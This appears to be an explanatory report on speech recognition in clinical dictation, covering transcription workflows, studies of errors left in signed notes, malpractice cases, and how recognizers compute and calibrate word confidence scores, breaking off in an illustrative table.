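# Confidence-highlighted speech recognition transcripts in clinical dictation

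## How a dictated note becomes a signed record

In clinical dictation, a clinician speaks a medical note aloud for a typist or software to transcribe. Typists with medical training did this work for a long time, but speech recognition software has taken over much of it in the past few decades. The software makes mistakes, and somebody has to find them before a clinician approves the note and other people begin using it to treat the patient. A confidence-highlighted transcript helps by marking on screen the words the software rates as most likely to be wrong.

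How much the aid can help depends on who does the checking and on what kind of mistake there is to find.

### Two routes from voice to record

Before software was involved, medical transcriptionists listened to a doctor's recording and typed it. *Medical transcriptionists* (Shniper, 2001), a US government guide to the occupation, describes how they used a headset and a foot pedal that paused the recording, then sent the typed report back to the doctor for signature or correction. They had to understand what the doctor meant, because some words sound the same on a recording, such as "ilium" (a bone in the hip) and "ileum" (part of the small intestine). Experienced transcriptionists also caught the doctor's own mistakes, such as a misspoken prescription, and asked about them.

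Back-end speech recognition keeps the transcriptionist but changes the task from typing to editing. The clinician dictates into a telephone or recorder, and a remote speech engine turns the audio into a draft. A transcriptionist checks the draft against the recording and corrects it. Where the audio is unintelligible, the transcriptionist leaves a blank, usually a gap between question marks, for the clinician to fill. The clinician then reviews the edited text and signs it. The signed note is the final version that the clinician has approved for the medical record.

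Clinicians may not notice that software is involved. Chavis (2012), in *Method Matters*, a trade-press article on dictation methods, described back-end recognition as invisible to physicians, some of whom did not know which system they were speaking to. This led to errors, because a doctor who doubles back in mid-sentence or tells the typist to correct something can leave gibberish in the draft where a human listener would have understood.

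*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes from dictation to signature. 144 physicians at two US health systems dictated them in 2016. The median dictation was 446 words long and took four minutes and 45 seconds. The edited text came back after a median of about an hour. Physicians took longer to sign, with a median of 23 hours and 25 minutes and one case of 146 days, though this is elapsed time, not time spent reading. Other staff could see the unsigned note in the meantime. During review, physicians added information to 59 of the notes and removed information from 37. A difference between the dictation and the signed note is therefore not always an error, and anyone who counts errors has to separate them from deliberate changes.

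Front-end speech recognition removes the transcriptionist. The clinician opens the patient's electronic record, speaks into a free-text field, watches the words appear, corrects them and saves the note. This is faster than other methods because the note is available as soon as the clinician finishes it. Roop's 2016 article for radiology managers, *Front- vs Back-End Speech Recognition*, quotes a records specialist at a Florida health system who put the turnaround for a progress note at two hours with traditional transcription and 40 minutes with back-end recognition.

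Front-end dictation removes the second reader, so only the person who dictated the note checks it, and nobody is assigned to play back a recording. Nick van Terheyden, then chief medical information officer at the dictation software company Nuance, told Chavis that "it's hard to see errors in your own documents", because people read what is already in their minds. But Tim Ruff of M*Modal, another vendor, told Roop that a physician who corrects the text on the spot is more likely to catch a critical mistake, because the patient is still fresh in mind. Both arguments are plausible, but neither man supported his with data.

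### Three kinds of word error

A recognizer can wrongly replace, add or leave out a word, and Zhou and colleagues collected examples of each error from real notes.

A substitution replaces one word with another. A physician dictated "Rapamune 4 mg" and the draft read "Verapamil 4 mg", which replaced a drug that suppresses the immune system with one that treats high blood pressure and heart conditions. An insertion adds a word that nobody said. In one note, an added "no" changed a finding that the patient had a bile duct obstruction into a finding that there was none. A deletion leaves out a spoken word. In one order for oxycodone every four hours, the draft omitted "PRN" ("as needed"), which changed an optional painkiller into a scheduled one. Neither the transcriptionist nor the physician corrected the omission, and it remained in the signed note.

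The usual measure of a recognizer's accuracy, the word error rate, adds the three together:

word error rate = (S + I + D) / N

Here S, I and D are the numbers of substituted, inserted and deleted words, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose a clinician says "The patient has no chest pain and takes lithium daily", which is ten words, and the draft reads "The patient has chest pain and takes Lasix twice daily". The draft has one deletion ("no"), one substitution ("Lasix", a diuretic, for "lithium", a treatment for bipolar disorder) and one insertion ("twice"). The word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%.

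The draft in this example also has ten words, so the errors can't be detected from its length. Because N counts the words in the correct transcript, not the draft, a recognizer that inserts enough extra words can have an error rate above 100%. The formula also gives every word the same weight. If the software had dropped "the" instead of "no", the rate would still be 30%, but the draft would not have wrongly reported chest pain. For that reason, Zhou and colleagues separately counted clinically significant errors, those that could plausibly change how a reader interprets the note and so affect the patient's care.

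Errors are also not counted the same way in all published rates. In one draft, "lamotrigine therapy" (lamotrigine is an epilepsy drug) came out as "layman will try therapy". Counted word by word, this is one substitution and two insertions, but Zhou and colleagues list it as a single medication error. A rate based on such errors can be lower than a word-by-word rate for the same draft.

These calculations need a correct transcript, which somebody has to make. In the 2018 study, a student played each recording repeatedly at different speeds, and the team checked the content of notes against the patient's chart, for example to confirm a half-audible drug name. A hospital could hardly do that for every note. A confidence score is a substitute that doesn't need a correct transcript. It is the recognizer's estimate, usually from 0 to 1, of the probability that a word it produced is correct. A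 confidence mark is the underline, colour or shade that an editing screen puts on words whose score falls below a chosen threshold. Deletion errors can't be marked this way because the missing words have no scores.

### Why a spellchecker misses these errors

Dictation needs more than the spellcheckers that word processors have had for decades. A spellchecker flags words that aren't in its dictionary. This works for typing because typing errors usually produce non-words. For example, one transcriptionist in the 2018 study typed "hom" for "him", which a spellchecker would catch.

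A speech recognizer can only output words from its own vocabulary, so its mistakes are correctly spelled words in the wrong place. Zhou calls these "real-word" errors in *NLP to Improve Accuracy and Quality of Dictated Medical Documents*, the final report on a federal grant that ran from 2015 to 2019. When a clinician says a word that is not in the vocabulary, the recognizer substitutes another. In one draft, a patient who had been driving a Camry was "driving an Academy".

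Some real-word errors are obvious from the words around them, such as "no facial Miami" where the clinician had said "hypomimia", a loss of facial expression. Others look correct to a reader who doesn't know the patient. In one of Zhou's examples, "lithium" was transcribed as "Lasix". "She is on Lasix" is an ordinary sentence, and only the rest of the note, which concerns a patient with bipolar disorder, suggests that it is wrong.

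The hardest errors to catch are those that read plausibly. Zhou and colleagues found a signed note that recorded a "grown mass" where the physician had dictated "groin mass". The two phrases sound almost alike, and masses do grow, so a hurried reader without the recording has little reason to question the note. Radiologists see the same problem with smaller errors. In *Speech Recognition Technology Shows Promise for Better Radiology Reports*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, David Yousem of Johns Hopkins lists errors that would pass a spellcheck: a "No" missing from the start of a sentence, "hyper" for "hypo", and millimetres for centimetres.

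### From transcriptionists to self-editing

Radiology stopped using transcriptionists early. Adam Flanders, a neuroradiologist in Philadelphia, told RSNA that radiologists used to rely on "savvy medical transcriptionists" to spot errors and omissions and send the report back before its release. The first speech recognition products offered little beyond a text editor with a spellchecker, so once the transcriptionists were gone, radiologists had to do all the checking themselves.

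The rest of medicine adopted speech recognition more slowly, through back-end systems. In 2001 Shniper found that software drafts were used mainly in radiology and pathology, and expected little reduction in the need for transcriptionists, since somebody would still have to correct the drafts. By 2012 hospitals across the United States were investing in back-end systems. Most would have preferred front-end recognition, which was expected to eliminate much of the transcription work, but according to a physician assistant whom Chavis interviewed, many physicians would have resisted so large a change. She agreed with them, calling the idea of doctors editing their own documents "financially ridiculous".

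Hospitals went ahead anyway, largely to save money and time, according to *The Evolution of Speech Recognition* by KLAS, a research firm that surveys buyers of health software. Roop reports that in KLAS's 2014 survey, nine in ten facilities planned to expand front-end recognition, even though half of the organizations named clinician adoption as the main obstacle. However, a Nuance executive conceded to Roop that although using fewer people is cheaper, a doctor's time costs more than anyone else's in the building.

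The two health systems in the 2018 study then made the same change. During the grant period, both replaced their older dictation products with Dragon Medical One, a newer Nuance product, and Zhou reports that front-end recognition was the main type at each by the end of that period. Some clinicians who answered the project's survey felt that this had not reduced their workload, because they now had to do the editing themselves. US hospitals in general probably made the move in the second half of the 2010s, with radiology doing so much earlier. The 2016 notes, which supply some of the best evidence on dictation errors, therefore went through a transcriptionist, a step that many notes now skip.

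The job figures fit this history. Shniper counts about 97,260 wage and salary jobs for transcriptionists in 1999, excluding the self-employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Transcriptionists* gives about 42,000 jobs for 2025 and projects a further 4% fall by 2035. The bureau attributes the decline to technology that lets physicians document visits in real time and lets each remaining transcriptionist handle more work. Back-end recognition has therefore shrunk, but editing a software draft against the audio is still the most common way transcriptionists produce a report.

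In 2025 and 2026, clinics use dictation alongside a newer tool, the ambient scribe. An ambient scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient, transcribes it, and uses a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce prose, to draft the note. Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, distinguish such systems from front-end dictation, which they describe as already widely used. "Generated summary" is a broader term for any clinical text that a language model composes from a patient's record or a recorded visit.

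Ambient scribes have spread fast. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2026) describes a large academic health system that offered one to more than 2,400 clinicians on a single day in January 2025. By June of that year, 62.6% of US hospitals that use Epic, a leading electronic record system, had adopted an ambient tool, according to TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools*. Epic's customers made up 42.4% of the hospitals in the sample, so these adopters alone were a little over a quarter of it. These percentages are of hospitals, not notes, and many clinicians at a hospital with an ambient scribe may still dictate.

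The two technologies are also merging into single products. In March 2025, Microsoft announced Dragon Copilot, which combines Dragon Medical One's dictation with Microsoft's ambient scribe (Microsoft, 2025). More than 100,000 clinicians were using it by February 2026, according to a company executive cited by Healthcare Brew (2026). A clinician can now dictate one paragraph and have a language model write the next, and then has to check both before signing.

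Three questions remain. How many errors are left in a dictated note after a clinician signs it? Can a recognizer's confidence scores identify those errors, and do people correct more of them when the screen marks low-confidence words? How much of the answer still applies when a language model has composed the text and there is no word-for-word original to compare it with?

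## Errors that remain in signed notes

Dictated notes that a transcriptionist has edited still contain about three errors per thousand words after the physician signs them. That rate is low, but in the study that measured it, more than four in ten signed notes had at least one error, and about one in thirteen had an error that could affect the patient's care. In other studies, the share of signed reports with serious errors ranges from about 2% to 23%. Much of this spread comes from differences in how researchers counted errors, which errors they called serious, and whether a transcriptionist had worked on the text before the physician signed it.

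### Four measures of error

Researchers count dictation errors in four main ways. The number of errors per 100 words shows how frequent errors are regardless of note length, while the number per note rises with length. The share of notes with any error counts a note with one wrong article the same as a note with thirty wrong words. The share with a clinically significant error is the best guide to patient risk, but someone has to judge which errors are significant.

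Few studies give the full set. Zhou and her team reviewed 122 articles on speech recognition in clinical documentation and found that most error studies reported errors per word, errors per note or the share of notes with errors, but rarely all three. The 217 notes that Zhou and colleagues followed from dictation to signature are useful here because all four measures are available for the same text:

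| | Software draft | After the transcriptionist | Signed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 words | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Errors per note (mean) | 37.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Notes with any error | 96.3% | 58.1% | 42.4% |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 63.6% | 14.7% | 7.8% |

Between the draft and the signed note, the number of errors fell by 96%, but the share of notes with any error fell by only a little more than half, because a note is counted until all its errors are corrected.

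A reader can't work out the share of notes with errors from the average number of errors per note. The signed notes averaged 1.5 errors each. If those errors had been distributed at random, about 78% of the notes (1 − e^(−1.5)) would have had at least one. The actual share was 42.4% because the errors were concentrated in certain notes. All 328 errors were in 92 of the 217 notes, about 3.6 each.

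*For the record*, a 2026 review of ambient scribes and related tools, states that human review reduced "clinically significant errors" from 63.6% to 7.8%. These percentages are shares of notes containing such errors, but they are easy to mistake for shares of all errors. In the drafts, 5.7% of errors were clinically significant, so a reader who made this mistake would overestimate that share elevenfold. The reader would also underestimate the effect of editing, which cut the number of clinically significant errors from 468 to 21, or by more than 95%.

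### What each reader removed

Zhou and colleagues randomly sampled 83 office notes, 75 discharge summaries and 59 operative notes, stratified by type. They checked each document's software draft, transcriptionist's edit and signed note against their own transcript of the audio. Two annotators marked the errors, and two practising physicians judged which were clinically significant.

Transcriptionists did most of the correcting. The drafts had 8,161 errors in 110,180 words, and the edited versions had 461, a reduction of about 94%. The signing physicians then brought the number down to 328, a further reduction of about 29%. These figures are net of any new errors introduced during editing or review.

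The 29% figure understates the physicians' review, because they saw only the errors that a trained editor had missed, and they did better on the errors that mattered. Transcriptionists reduced the clinically significant errors from 468 to 41, and physicians reduced them to 21. Physicians removed about half of the significant errors they received but only about 27% of the others. The numbers are small, but they suggest that physicians read for clinical meaning and leave minor wording errors uncorrected.

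Even among clinical details, physicians corrected some errors more often than others. Six of the 15 medication errors left after transcription remained in the signed notes, compared with 18 of 21 diagnosis errors and all 15 errors in physical examination findings. Physicians removed 59% of the errors left after transcription in office notes, but 19% in operative notes and 16% in discharge summaries. Length is unlikely to be the main reason, because discharge summaries averaged about 570 words and office notes about 430, and the error rate did not correlate with word count at any stage.

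The paper these percentages come from contains a misprint. Its summary of error rates lists 239 errors in office notes after transcription, or 0.7 per 100 words, but its breakdown by error type lists 128, which makes the rate 0.4. Only 128 gives the stated total of 461. The paper also gives the number of notes with errors at that stage as 129, but its percentage and subtotals both fit 126.

Deletions were the most common kind of error throughout, rising from 35% of the errors in the drafts to 41% in the signed notes (133 of 328). Because confidence marks can't show deletions, even perfect confidence scores could have flagged at most about 59% of the errors in the signed notes. The true maximum is probably lower, since transcriptionists and physicians introduced some of the errors.

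Draft quality also poorly predicted the quality of the signed note. Drafts at one of the two health systems had slightly more errors than at the other (7.6 versus 6.6 per 100 words, a difference that could be due to chance), but its signed notes had fewer (0.2 versus 0.6). The difference in the signed notes arose during editing, whatever its cause.

The true error counts are probably somewhat higher than the published ones. When both annotators marked the same 33 documents, each missed about 22% of the errors the other found. Most errors that only one annotator found were minor changes to ordinary English words, but a fifth involved clinical information. The two physicians agreed on clinical significance 85.7% of the time. All of the notes came from a single back-end service, so another vendor's software or other transcriptionists might have produced different results.

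### Notes and reports that clinicians edited themselves

Radiologists lost their transcriptionists early, and for that reason most of the evidence on self-edited text comes from radiology.

*Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Radiology Reports Associated With Speech Recognition Software* (Ringler, Goss and Bartholmai, 2015) describes the largest audit, which took place at the Mayo Clinic. Every month from January 2011 to April 2014, 13 transcriptionists proofread a random 5% of each radiologist's signed reports, for a total of 213,977 reports by 147 radiologists. They ignored punctuation and counted each report once, under its worst error. They called an error "material" if they could not readily tell from the report what the radiologist had meant. That test catches garbled sentences but can miss errors that read fluently, such as "left" for "right". Mayo's low figure for material errors therefore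 probably undercounts the errors that Zhou's physicians would have called significant.

At Tygerberg Hospital in Cape Town, radiologists could use speech recognition and edit the result themselves, or dictate to a typist and check the typed report. *The accuracy of radiology speech recognition reports* (du Toit, Hattingh and Pitcher, 2015) compared the first 300 reports of each kind from March 2010, six weeks after speech recognition had come into full use. One observer checked the text for errors, and three senior radiologists decided together which were clinically significant, meaning unclear to clinicians or able to affect the patient's management. Some errors were plainly nonsense, such as "no boy metastases" for "no bony metastases", but others were less obvious, such as "severe carcinoma" for "liver carcinoma". The radiologists chose their own method, so part of the difference between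 the two sets of reports could come from differences between the radiologists who used each method.

Basma and colleagues (2011), a Toronto team, made a similar comparison for breast imaging. Zhou and colleagues cite them as finding major errors in 23% of speech recognition reports and 4% of conventionally dictated ones, a roughly sixfold difference. According to HealthExec's *Speech recognition linked with errors in half of breast imaging reports*, a major error was one that could have affected understanding of the report or altered the patient's care. Diagnostic Imaging's *Speech recognition brings breast imaging report errors* reported that speech recognition reports were eight times as likely to contain a major error after adjustment for academic rank, native language and type of imaging.

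The main audit outside radiology comes from emergency medicine. Goss and colleagues (2016) randomly sampled 100 notes that attending physicians had dictated in the first half of 2012. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* reports that they found 1.3 errors per note, with critical errors in 15% of notes. The share of errors that were critical was also about 15%, and later accounts sometimes quote one figure and sometimes the other.

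| Text checked | With any error | With a serious error (each study's own test) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues: 217 mixed notes, edited by transcriptionists | 42.4% | 7.8% |
| Ringler and colleagues: 213,977 self-edited radiology reports | 9.7% | 1.9% |
| du Toit and colleagues: 300 self-edited radiology reports, 2010 | 25.6% | 9.6% |
| du Toit and colleagues: 300 typed radiology reports, 2010 | 9.3% | 2.3% |
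| du Toit and colleagues: 300 self-edited radiology reports, 2014 | 24.3% | 6% |
| Basma and colleagues: self-edited breast imaging reports | about half | 23% |
| Goss and colleagues: 100 emergency notes | 71% | 15% |

Three other radiology audits found error rates in or above this range. AuntMinnie's *Speech recognition technology shows double-digit error rate* describes a review at Thomas Jefferson University Hospital in Philadelphia that found significant errors in almost one in five reports signed by attending radiologists in February and March 2006. At the University of Michigan, Quint and colleagues (2008) found errors of any kind in 22% of reports. Health Imaging's *Speech recognition brings pros and cons to the radiology report* covers a University of Maryland study in which 68% of more than 17,000 finalized reports had errors, "15 percent of which" could change the report's meaning.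 If that means 15% of the faulty reports, about one report in ten had such an error, which is close to the first Cape Town result.

### Why the rates differ so much

In the table, Zhou's edited notes had errors more often than Mayo's self-edited reports, but this doesn't show that transcriptionists make little difference, because the two teams looked for errors in different ways. Zhou and colleagues compared every word with the audio, so they could find a wrong word that fitted its sentence. The Mayo transcriptionists proofread finished reports, and their paper mentions no recordings. Without audio, a proofreader can find only the errors that look wrong. Comparisons within one department are the fairest tests of a transcriptionist's effect, and in both Cape Town and Toronto the self-edited reports had serious errors at least four times as often as the typed ones.

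Length accounts for another part of the spread. A chest X-ray report may be a few lines long, while the notes in Zhou's sample averaged 507 words. At Mayo, the odds of an error were 3.72 times as high in reports on cross-sectional scans, such as CT and MRI, as in reports on plain X-rays. Ringler and colleagues thought that longer reports might be one reason, but they did not measure length.

Goss's emergency notes and Zhou's signed notes had nearly the same number of errors per note, at 1.3 and 1.5, but 71% of the emergency notes had an error, against 42.4% of Zhou's. The emergency department's errors were spread across notes roughly as if they had occurred at random, while Zhou's were concentrated in fewer notes. The share of notes with a serious error was twice as high in the emergency department, a difference that a hospital tracking only errors per note would miss.

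Some published comparisons overlook such differences. Du Toit and colleagues in Cape Town concluded that their 25% error rate was within international norms, partly because Basma's team in Toronto had reported 23%. But the 25% covers errors of any kind, while the 23% covers only major errors. Toronto's rate of major errors was more than twice Cape Town's.

Studies disagree on whether people who speak English as a second language make more errors. In Cape Town, 27.6% of the speech recognition reports by radiologists with English as a second language had errors, compared with 19.5% for those with English as their home language. The Toronto and Michigan teams found no such effect. Seniority made no clear difference in Cape Town or Toronto. Practice alone doesn't seem to help much either, since the Cape Town error rate was almost unchanged after four years. The hospital had not updated the software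 in that time, so the comparison tests users' experience, not newer technology. Mayo's overall error rate did fall slightly over 40 months, and Ringler and colleagues suggest that a quality programme with regular feedback may reduce errors.

The timing of the review could also affect how many errors remain. AuntMinnieEurope's *Speech recognition produces errors in breast reports* reports that, according to Basma's team, radiologists who use speech recognition usually sign at once, and a review six to 24 hours after dictation may catch more errors. This is plausible but unproven. The physicians in Zhou's study signed after a median of nearly a day and still left most of the remaining errors uncorrected, including some blanks that transcriptionists had left for them to fill.

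Clinicians tend to underestimate the errors in their own notes. Most of the Michigan radiologists put their own error rate below 10%, less than half the department's actual rate, which was the main point of AuntMinnie's article *Radiologists underestimate overlooked SR report errors*. This is a problem for any review that depends on the author, because someone who expects few errors has little reason to read closely.

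### Experiments with dictation and typing

Audits can't show whether dictation is worse than typing, because clinicians choose how to write their notes and typed notes have errors too. In an earlier study, Zhou's team found 0.45 errors per 100 words in typed notes, slightly more than in signed notes that went through a transcriptionist. Two experiments directly compared front-end dictation with typing, with opposite results.

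*Interfacing With the Electronic Health Record (EHR)*, a 2022 review, describes an Australian study in which Hodgson and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned documentation tasks to 35 emergency department clinicians. Zhou and colleagues cite the study's finding that documents made with speech recognition had 4.3 times as many errors as those made with keyboard and mouse, and took 18% longer. Hodgson's team attributed part of the increase in errors to poor integration between the speech software and the record system. If so, better integration might prevent some of those errors.

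In the second experiment, part of Zhou's federal grant project, ten physicians created fictional patient notes by front-end dictation and by typing while the researchers recorded the screen. The finished typed notes contained 57 uncorrected errors and the dictated ones 30, but with so few physicians, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). The physicians also noticed and fixed far more errors when typing (678) than when dictating (82), probably because typing slips are common and easy to see.

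The recognizer made 63 errors in these sessions, and the physicians corrected 37 of them. They corrected all eight errors in medical terms, such as diagnoses, procedures or drug names, but missed 26 of the other 55. The missed errors involved pronouns, articles, general English words, punctuation and negations.

Non-medical errors can still be harmful, because they include negations. A wrong "he" or "she" can also make a reader wonder whether the note belongs to another patient. Zhou does not say how many of the 26 were negations, so it is unclear from the experiment how many of the missed errors were dangerous. The experiment was also small and used fictional patients, and people who know a camera is recording them may proofread more carefully than usual.

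When asked which errors were most common, eight of the ten physicians mentioned names and six mentioned medication names, but the most common errors in the recordings involved short words such as pronouns and articles (20 of 63) and general English words (16). A 2026 review by Atiku and colleagues also lists short, frequent words among the common sources of error, along with numbers and abbreviations. A physician who checks the drug names and skims the rest will miss many of the errors. Confidence marks could in principle draw attention to these short words if the recognizer gives them low confidence when it gets them wrong.

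Errors also persist in nurses' notes after editing. In *Evaluation and comparison of errors on nursing notes* (2022), 28% of the admission notes made with online speech recognition still had errors after correction. The online software dropped words when the internet connection slowed down, so words could be missing even when the nurse spoke clearly.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Most of these audits are more than ten years old. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, so it is reasonable to expect fewer errors in signed notes today, but no recent study appears to have checked this by comparing signed dictated notes with their recordings.

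*A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested unedited drafts from eight systems, using recordings of one speaker reading 100 published surgical case reports aloud. One system was Dragon Medical One, which both of Zhou's health systems later adopted. At least one clinically significant error appeared in 68% of its transcripts, compared with 63.6% of Zhou's drafts from 2016. The best system, in which a language model corrected another model's output, had such errors in 30% of its transcripts.

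The software may still have improved over the decade. The experiment used surgical journal prose, which is dense with rare terms, and a single voice, which can't represent all clinicians. O'Kane also defined significance differently, counting only errors that are not obvious on inspection. That makes the result more worrying for self-editing, because a tired physician is most likely to miss those errors. The experiment also supports the explanation based on length, since each additional 100 words roughly tripled the odds that a Dragon Medical One transcript contained a clinically significant error.

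Two large audits of recent radiology reports come from China, and neither is clearly about dictation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, had two senior radiologists label 95,582 reports from March to May 2025. They found at least one error in 4.6% of the reports, even though a senior radiologist had already routinely reviewed each one. The labellers saw only the text, not the images or patient records, and looked for problems such as a contradiction between the findings and the conclusion. The methods section describes how junior radiologists drafted the reports but doesn't mention dictation, so many of the errors may come from typing or from the radiologist's reasoning. *RadCLARE* (2025), a paper on an automatic error detector, reports 506 errors in 1,000 randomly selected reports. This is hard to reconcile with a rate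 of 4.6%, even if many reports had several errors, and the most likely reason is that the two teams counted different things.

The share of signed notes with a serious error is uncertain for front-end dictation in 2026. Older self-edited reports and notes suggest somewhere between 2% and 23%, though the Mayo figure at the bottom of that range is probably too low. Better recognizers should have reduced the share, but the loss of the transcriptionist, who removed 94% of the errors in Zhou's study, tends to raise it.

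### Evidence of harm to patients

There is far less evidence on whether dictation errors have actually hurt patients.

The main source is a review of closed malpractice claims by Topaz, Schaffer and colleagues (2018), in *Medical Malpractice Trends*. According to the trade article *Speech recognition technology for EDs may increase malpractice risks*, they found nine cases of patient harm involving speech recognition errors among about 51,000 claims (about one in 5,700). Zhou, who worked on the review, said in the article that the technology had contributed to these cases but had not directly caused the harm. Topaz added that the team could not be certain how far the errors were related to careless documentation in general.

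These nine cases can't be used to estimate how often dictation errors cause harm. A case enters such a database only if a patient is injured, suspects a mistake and brings a claim, and it counts only if the file shows that speech recognition was involved. Many of the 51,000 claims had nothing to do with dictated notes. The rise in cases over time might simply reflect wider use of the software.

The same article shows how an error can affect treatment. A 25-year-old woman came to an emergency department with an arm infection, and the physician dictated that she had missed her "period". The software treated the word as a command and inserted a punctuation mark. When she returned the next day with a worse infection, she received a prescription for an antibiotic that is contraindicated in pregnancy. The article doesn't say whether she was pregnant or came to any harm.

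The best-known case is a fatal insulin overdose, though it is weaker evidence about speech recognition than its reputation suggests. *Transcription error results in medication dose that is fatal* (Rubin, Russell and Cohn, 2013) describes a 59-year-old woman whose physician dictated 8 units, but whose discharge summary listed 80. Staff at a rehabilitation facility gave her 80 units, her heart and breathing stopped, and she died eight days later. A jury awarded her family $140 million.

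The Joint Commission's *Speech recognition technology translates to patient risk* (2015), a safety notice from the main US hospital accreditor, presents this as a speech recognition case in which a foreign company edited the draft. Rubin and colleagues write that workers in India transcribed the dictation, and they don't mention speech software. Either way, the physician had never signed the summary. A nurse copied the dose from the unreviewed text onto an order form that bore the physician's signature, and nobody at either institution questioned a dose ten times too high. The case shows how dangerous an unsigned draft can be when other staff can access it, but it doesn't show how many errors remain after a physician's review.

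The notice, which the Joint Commission updated in 2022, also credits Topaz and colleagues with finding that speech recognition notes have four times the error rate of other notes. That number probably comes from Hodgson's experiment rather than the malpractice claims, because it is so close to Hodgson's result.

Some clinicians respond to the risk of errors by adding a disclaimer to their notes. The Joint Commission quotes one that warns of "sound-a-like" substitutions and tells the reader to recognize them from context. Such a disclaimer helps little when the error fits its context. In one of the Joint Commission's examples, "40 mg" of a diuretic became "400 mg", which a reader would recognize as wrong only if they already knew the usual dose. The Joint Commission instead advises hospitals to have a documentation specialist check a random 1% of speech recognition documents, if possible before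 they reach the patient's chart.

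## What a recognizer's confidence score measures

A confidence score measures how highly a recognizer rated the word it printed relative to the alternatives, not whether the clinician said that word. Wrong words tend to get lower scores than correct ones, but the difference is often too small to rely on. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested nine speech recognition systems on non-medical recordings. Only about half of the words with low scores were wrong, and about half of the wrong words had scores too high to be marked.

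### Competing words in a confusion network

Older recognizers combined an acoustic model, which scored how well a stretch of sound matched a word, with a language model, which scored how likely that word was in its sentence. The recognizer stored the results in a word lattice, a network in which each link is a possible word and each path from start to end is a possible transcript.

Mangu, Brill and Stolcke, in *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, describe how to turn a lattice into a word confusion network, which lists the competing words at each moment with their probabilities. The method has four steps:

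1. Calculate the probability of each path, P(W|A) = P(W) × P(A|W) / Σ, where W is the word sequence, A is the audio and Σ is the sum of the same product over all paths.
2. For each word, add up the probabilities of all the paths that contain it at that moment.
3. Group the words that compete for the same stretch of audio. The algorithm first merges copies of the same word that overlap in time, then groups different words, giving preference to those that sound alike.
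4. Assign any remaining probability in a group to a "null word", the possibility that nobody spoke a word there.

The probabilities in each group now sum to 1. The recognizer prints the most probable word, and that word's probability is its confidence score. Suppose the paths with "lithium" at one point have a total probability of 0.55, those with "Lasix" 0.40 and those with no word 0.05. The recognizer prints "lithium" with a score of 0.55, which is low because "Lasix" was also fairly probable.

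The probabilities cover only the alternatives in the lattice, which may not include the correct word. In one of Mangu's examples, the speaker said "I'm doing fine", but none of the ten most probable transcripts contained "I'm". The candidates for the first word were "by" (0.45) and "I" (0.34). Rescaled to sum to 1, these figures would give "by" a score of 0.57. Such scores therefore tend to overestimate accuracy, as Mangu and colleagues point out. In their test on telephone conversations, about a quarter of the groups had only one candidate, and that candidate was wrong 3% of the time.

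### Softmax scores in current recognizers

Most current recognizers are end-to-end systems, in which a single neural network turns audio into text. It produces the text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token depends on all the tokens before it. Alternative transcripts therefore branch like a tree and don't rejoin, which makes it impractical to build a lattice and add up the paths through each word. *Confidence Estimation for Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) explains that the obvious substitute is the softmax probability, which the network already calculates when it chooses a token.

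At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score. The softmax function converts these into probabilities:

confidence = e^(score of the chosen token) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with raw scores of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Real vocabularies are much larger. One version of OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used recognizer, has 51,865 tokens.

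A long drug name may take several tokens, so developers also need a rule for combining the tokens' scores. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, use the average. Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, use the lowest, which worked best in their tests. A name whose three tokens score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 gets 0.75 if developers use the average and 0.40 if they use the lowest.

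Scores are well calibrated if they match actual accuracy, so that words with a score of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. Softmax scores are often too high, for several reasons. Large, deep networks tend to be poorly calibrated. During training, the network predicts each token from the correct preceding text, but in use it may have to continue from its own mistake, which makes its scores less reliable. Softmax also only compares tokens with one another, so a token can score high even if none of them fits the sound well.

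Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem by keeping only recordings whose scores exceeded a threshold, then raising the threshold. The word error rate of the remaining transcripts fell steadily with an older type of recognizer, but with an end-to-end model it spiked near the top of the scale because some of the highest-scoring transcripts were wrong. Adding a separate language model lowered the word error rate on clean speech from 7.5% to 6.8% but made the softmax scores less informative.

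Scores can also be too low. A recognizer usually looks for the transcript with the best total score, so it sometimes prints a token that ranked second at its step. Jia and Van hamme point out that such a token can't have a softmax score above 0.5, because another token scored at least as high. A correct word can therefore get a low score even when the rest of the sentence strongly supports it.

Background noise makes overconfidence worse. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, added speech-like noise to recordings and found that Whisper's scores were reasonably calibrated when the noise was low or moderate. When the noise was 5 to 18 decibels louder than the speech, 11.1% of all tokens were wrong but still scored above 0.7. Few clinicians dictate in noise that loud, but the figure was still 5% when the speech was 5 to 10 decibels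 louder than the noise, which is more plausible on a busy ward.

### Confidence, correctness and clinical importance

A word's confidence score, its correctness and its importance to the patient's care are three separate things. Suppose a clinician dictates "There is a groin mass with fever. She takes Rapamune." The draft reads "There is a grown mass with no fever. She takes Rapamune." The scores below are invented, but plausible:

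| Word in the draft | Score | Correct? | Effect on the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| grown | 0.93 | No, the clinician said "groin" | The location of the mass is lost |
| no | 0.72 | No, nobody said it | A fever is reported as absent |
| Rapamune | 0.58 | Yes | None |

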